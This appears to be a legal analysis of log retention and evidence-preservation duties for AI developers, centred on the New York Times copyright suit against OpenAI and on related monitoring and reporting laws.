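A company may delete its records on an ordinary schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit in which they would matter. Federal courts then require it to keep the relevant records. A general worry that somebody might sue one day usually doesn't trigger this duty, but a letter from a publisher that lists its songs and threatens to sue would.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies if a company should have kept the records, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling jurors to presume they were unfavorable or deciding the case against the company outright.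 In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the judge need only find this intent more likely than not.

Deleting logs can therefore lower legal risk only if a developer sets its deletion schedule before a dispute arises. Large AI developers face several copyright suits at once, so they almost always have a duty to keep some logs. How many they must keep is hard to determine, and the suits against OpenAI in New York are the fullest test so far.

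### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in January 2024 it reminded the company in writing to keep ChatGPT's answers and records of users' requests. A year later, the Times and other publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or remove the details that identified the users.

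By May 2025, OpenAI had not committed to preserving its output logs. Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein, who kept the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

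Stein's inference is plausible for a person who has been getting around a newspaper's paywall, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, and nobody knew the proportions. The order required OpenAI to keep all of them so that a court could later examine a tiny fraction. In October 2025 Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the order. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats deleted from 26 September onward, about four and a half months after the order began, but it still had to hold what it had already set aside. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advises companies to propose narrower, more private arrangements before a court imposes a broad one.

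### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the preserved logs. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations in compressed storage and said it could search their text only after decompressing them. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

They needed a large sample because reproductions of their articles are rare. OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be between 200 and 1,200 conversations in the sample. If a share *p* of all conversations contains the publishers' text, a random sample of *n* will usually contain

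*np* ± 2√(*np*)

of them. At the lower rate, 20 million conversations would yield 200, give or take 28, an error of about 14 percent. With 120 million the error would be about 6 percent.

In October 2025 the parties disagreed over how much of the sample the publishers would see. OpenAI proposed to search it for the publishers' text, hand over the matches, and use classifiers to describe the remaining conversations. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them with identifying details removed.

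OpenAI's main objection was that disclosure would expose the private chats of people who had nothing to do with the suit. A chat about someone's immigration status, medical history or trading strategy is still private after the name is removed, and the remaining details may still identify the person. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained of unequal treatment, since Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own employees' chats with OpenAI's models. The company's strongest precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped phone calls that had not first been limited to relevant ones. In a November letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's whole concern "a pretext."

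On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that he found users well enough protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the material. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) adds that he found conversations without the publishers' work could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

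Stein reviewed Wang's decisions only for clear error, so his ruling doesn't establish that her method was the best one. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding the decisions "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law." His point about voluntary disclosure distinguishes the wiretap case, where the speakers did not know anyone was listening. It is less persuasive about privacy, because someone who describes a diagnosis to ChatGPT has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers.

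OpenAI's proposal also had a weakness. The company wanted to use the unrelated conversations as evidence that people mostly use ChatGPT lawfully, and the publishers were entitled to check that claim with something better than OpenAI's own classifiers. But they needed only about 10,000 of the 20 million conversations to do so, because a random sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of any kind of use to within one percentage point. Searching all 20 million for the publishers' text and disclosing 10,000 in full would have answered most of both sides' questions while exposing far fewer people's conversations.

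OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. Anthropic had avoided this dispute in the music publishers' suit by agreeing to produce its whole sample of five million prompts and answers.

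### Eighty-eight million from before the filter

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles. They are therefore better evidence of what the model itself would reproduce than later logs are. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes them as recently discovered and anonymous.

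Under the name Project Giraffe, OpenAI's staff studied how often its models repeated text from their training data, and assembled collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations. OpenAI told the court that the collections were unrepresentative and useless to the case, but the publishers suing it obtained them, so the company's study of its own product became evidence for the publishers.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled these records. The News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and had kept deleting them after Wang's order. They also alleged that it had repeatedly told the court it could not search its logs for particular text, when Project Giraffe had already built tools to do so. They said OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and, shortly after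 the Times sued, had searched its API logs for the examples attached to the newspaper's complaint. In their view, the company was willing to search when the results might help it.

Some of the missing conversations belonged to the agreed sample. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. These replacements could bias the sample if users did not delete chats at random. For example, if protected text appeared in 0.001 percent of the surviving conversations and ten times as often in a million deleted ones, the original sample would have contained about 290 reproductions and the altered one about 200. The publishers would miss nearly a third of the evidence.

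The news outlets asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI answered in August that they were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the motion as an escalation before what could be a landmark trial. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a chronology with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

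The publishers' account is one side's argument, and many passages in the public version are blacked out. If the account is right, OpenAI is in trouble less for studying its logs than for denying that it could. The lost evidence may also have helped OpenAI. The publishers themselves estimate that at least 99.994 percent of conversations have nothing to do with their work, which supports OpenAI's argument that people mainly use ChatGPT for other things. If the judge excludes the sample, OpenAI will lose its best proof of that.

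### Laws that protect or require monitoring

Section 512(m) of the 1998 Act lets a service keep its safe harbor without monitoring its users or looking for signs of infringement. A service that monitors voluntarily gets no special protection, and must remove any infringing file it finds or lose its defense. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, the Second Circuit held that section 512(m) limits the doctrine of willful blindness but does not abolish it, so a service may decline to search for infringement but may not deliberately avoid learning about a particular clip.

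Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to solving the problem. A host does not lose its protection from liability solely because it investigates illegal material on its own initiative, in good faith and with care. But if an investigation gives the host actual knowledge of a particular illegal file, the host must remove it quickly to stay protected. In effect, a European host is safe if it searches and acts on what it finds, and only the second developer in the opening example could fail to act on ten infringements without consequence. Article 7 is also of limited use to a chatbot's developer, because the protection from liability probably doesn't cover the chatbot's own answers.

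Other laws require developers to report what they find. American online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they actually know of it, but the statute does not require them to search for it. The statute may not cover chatbot companies, because it takes its definition of a provider from the privacy law that Judge Corley was not persuaded applies to ChatGPT. The large developers report such material anyway. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

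Newer laws apply to AI developers specifically. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have had to track, document and report serious incidents since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

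A duty that begins only when a company knows something, like the American duty on child abuse material, gives a careless company another reason not to look. New York's rule removes that reason because a companion service breaks the law if it has no means of detection. None of these laws requires a developer to search for copied songs, but a developer that keeps logs and employs staff to meet its safety duties will also hold the records that copyright owners want.

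### Retention, action and records

The most defensible way to keep fewer logs is to limit how long each kind of record is kept according to its purpose, and to set those limits before anyone threatens to sue. European data protection law already requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Short limits also protect users, because deleted conversations cannot be handed to a plaintiff's lawyers. In *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a source told Coyer and Soni that the retained information that is "so useful for their business can become part of litigation."

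Short storage limits make safety research harder. Some misuse shows up only across many requests over weeks, which is why Anthropic now requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models. An investigator who discovers in June that a group has been misusing a chatbot since January would find most of the earlier conversations deleted. A developer can lose less evidence by keeping flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, or by keeping a small random sample without names for research. Project Giraffe's collections show that a court may order the company to hand over such a sample, and removing the names does not make it harmless, for the reasons OpenAI gave in its objections.

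The developer also needs a way to pause its deletion schedule. A developer that can suspend deletion for one category of records, or search conversations for a list of titles before deleting them, can more easily offer a court a narrower alternative to keeping everything. Wang imposed her broad order after asking OpenAI for a narrower solution and not getting one. But a company that builds a search tool could no longer claim that searching is too difficult. The tool would also let staff search users' private conversations, so the company would need strict limits on who could use it.

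When staff confirm infringement or other misuse, the developer should act quickly. *Cox* removed the main copyright reason to do so, but a developer that keeps supplying a known counterfeiter can still be liable under trademark law, and one that leaves a known gap in its lyrics filter risks higher damages for its own infringement. Injury suits also depend on what a company did after its staff recognized a danger. But acting quickly has drawbacks. Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans in six months, and each mistaken ban cut off a customer who may have done nothing wrong. Closing an account at once can also end an investigation before staff have learned how the person got around the safeguards. For infringement, a developer can often block the song and leave the account open. This stops the copying with less harm to the user, and no more people need to read the conversation.

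When most flags are wrong, a developer that acts on every flag would punish many innocent people, but acting only on reviewed cases requires employees to read more private conversations. Developers can limit that reading by sending reviewers the flagged passage first, and the whole conversation only if the passage doesn't settle whether the user misused the model.

A developer should also write down why it made important decisions, such as loosening a filter, leaving a gap in its safeguards or not calling the police. Since *Cox*, many copyright disputes depend on a company's purpose, and a note written at the time is better evidence of that purpose than an executive's testimony years later.

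The same note will hurt a company whose reasons were bad, and fear of this may lead staff to write less, or less honestly. That would harm safety research, which depends on employees describing failures plainly to one another. Anthropic's remark that models memorize "A LOT" was useful candor, and it later appeared in a plaintiff's brief. Consulting lawyers protects the legal advice, but not the facts about what the model did. Records can also explain a decision without repeating users' words. For example, a note could record that staff checked 400 refused requests and found 370 of them lawful, although nobody could later verify the count unless the company also kept the sample.
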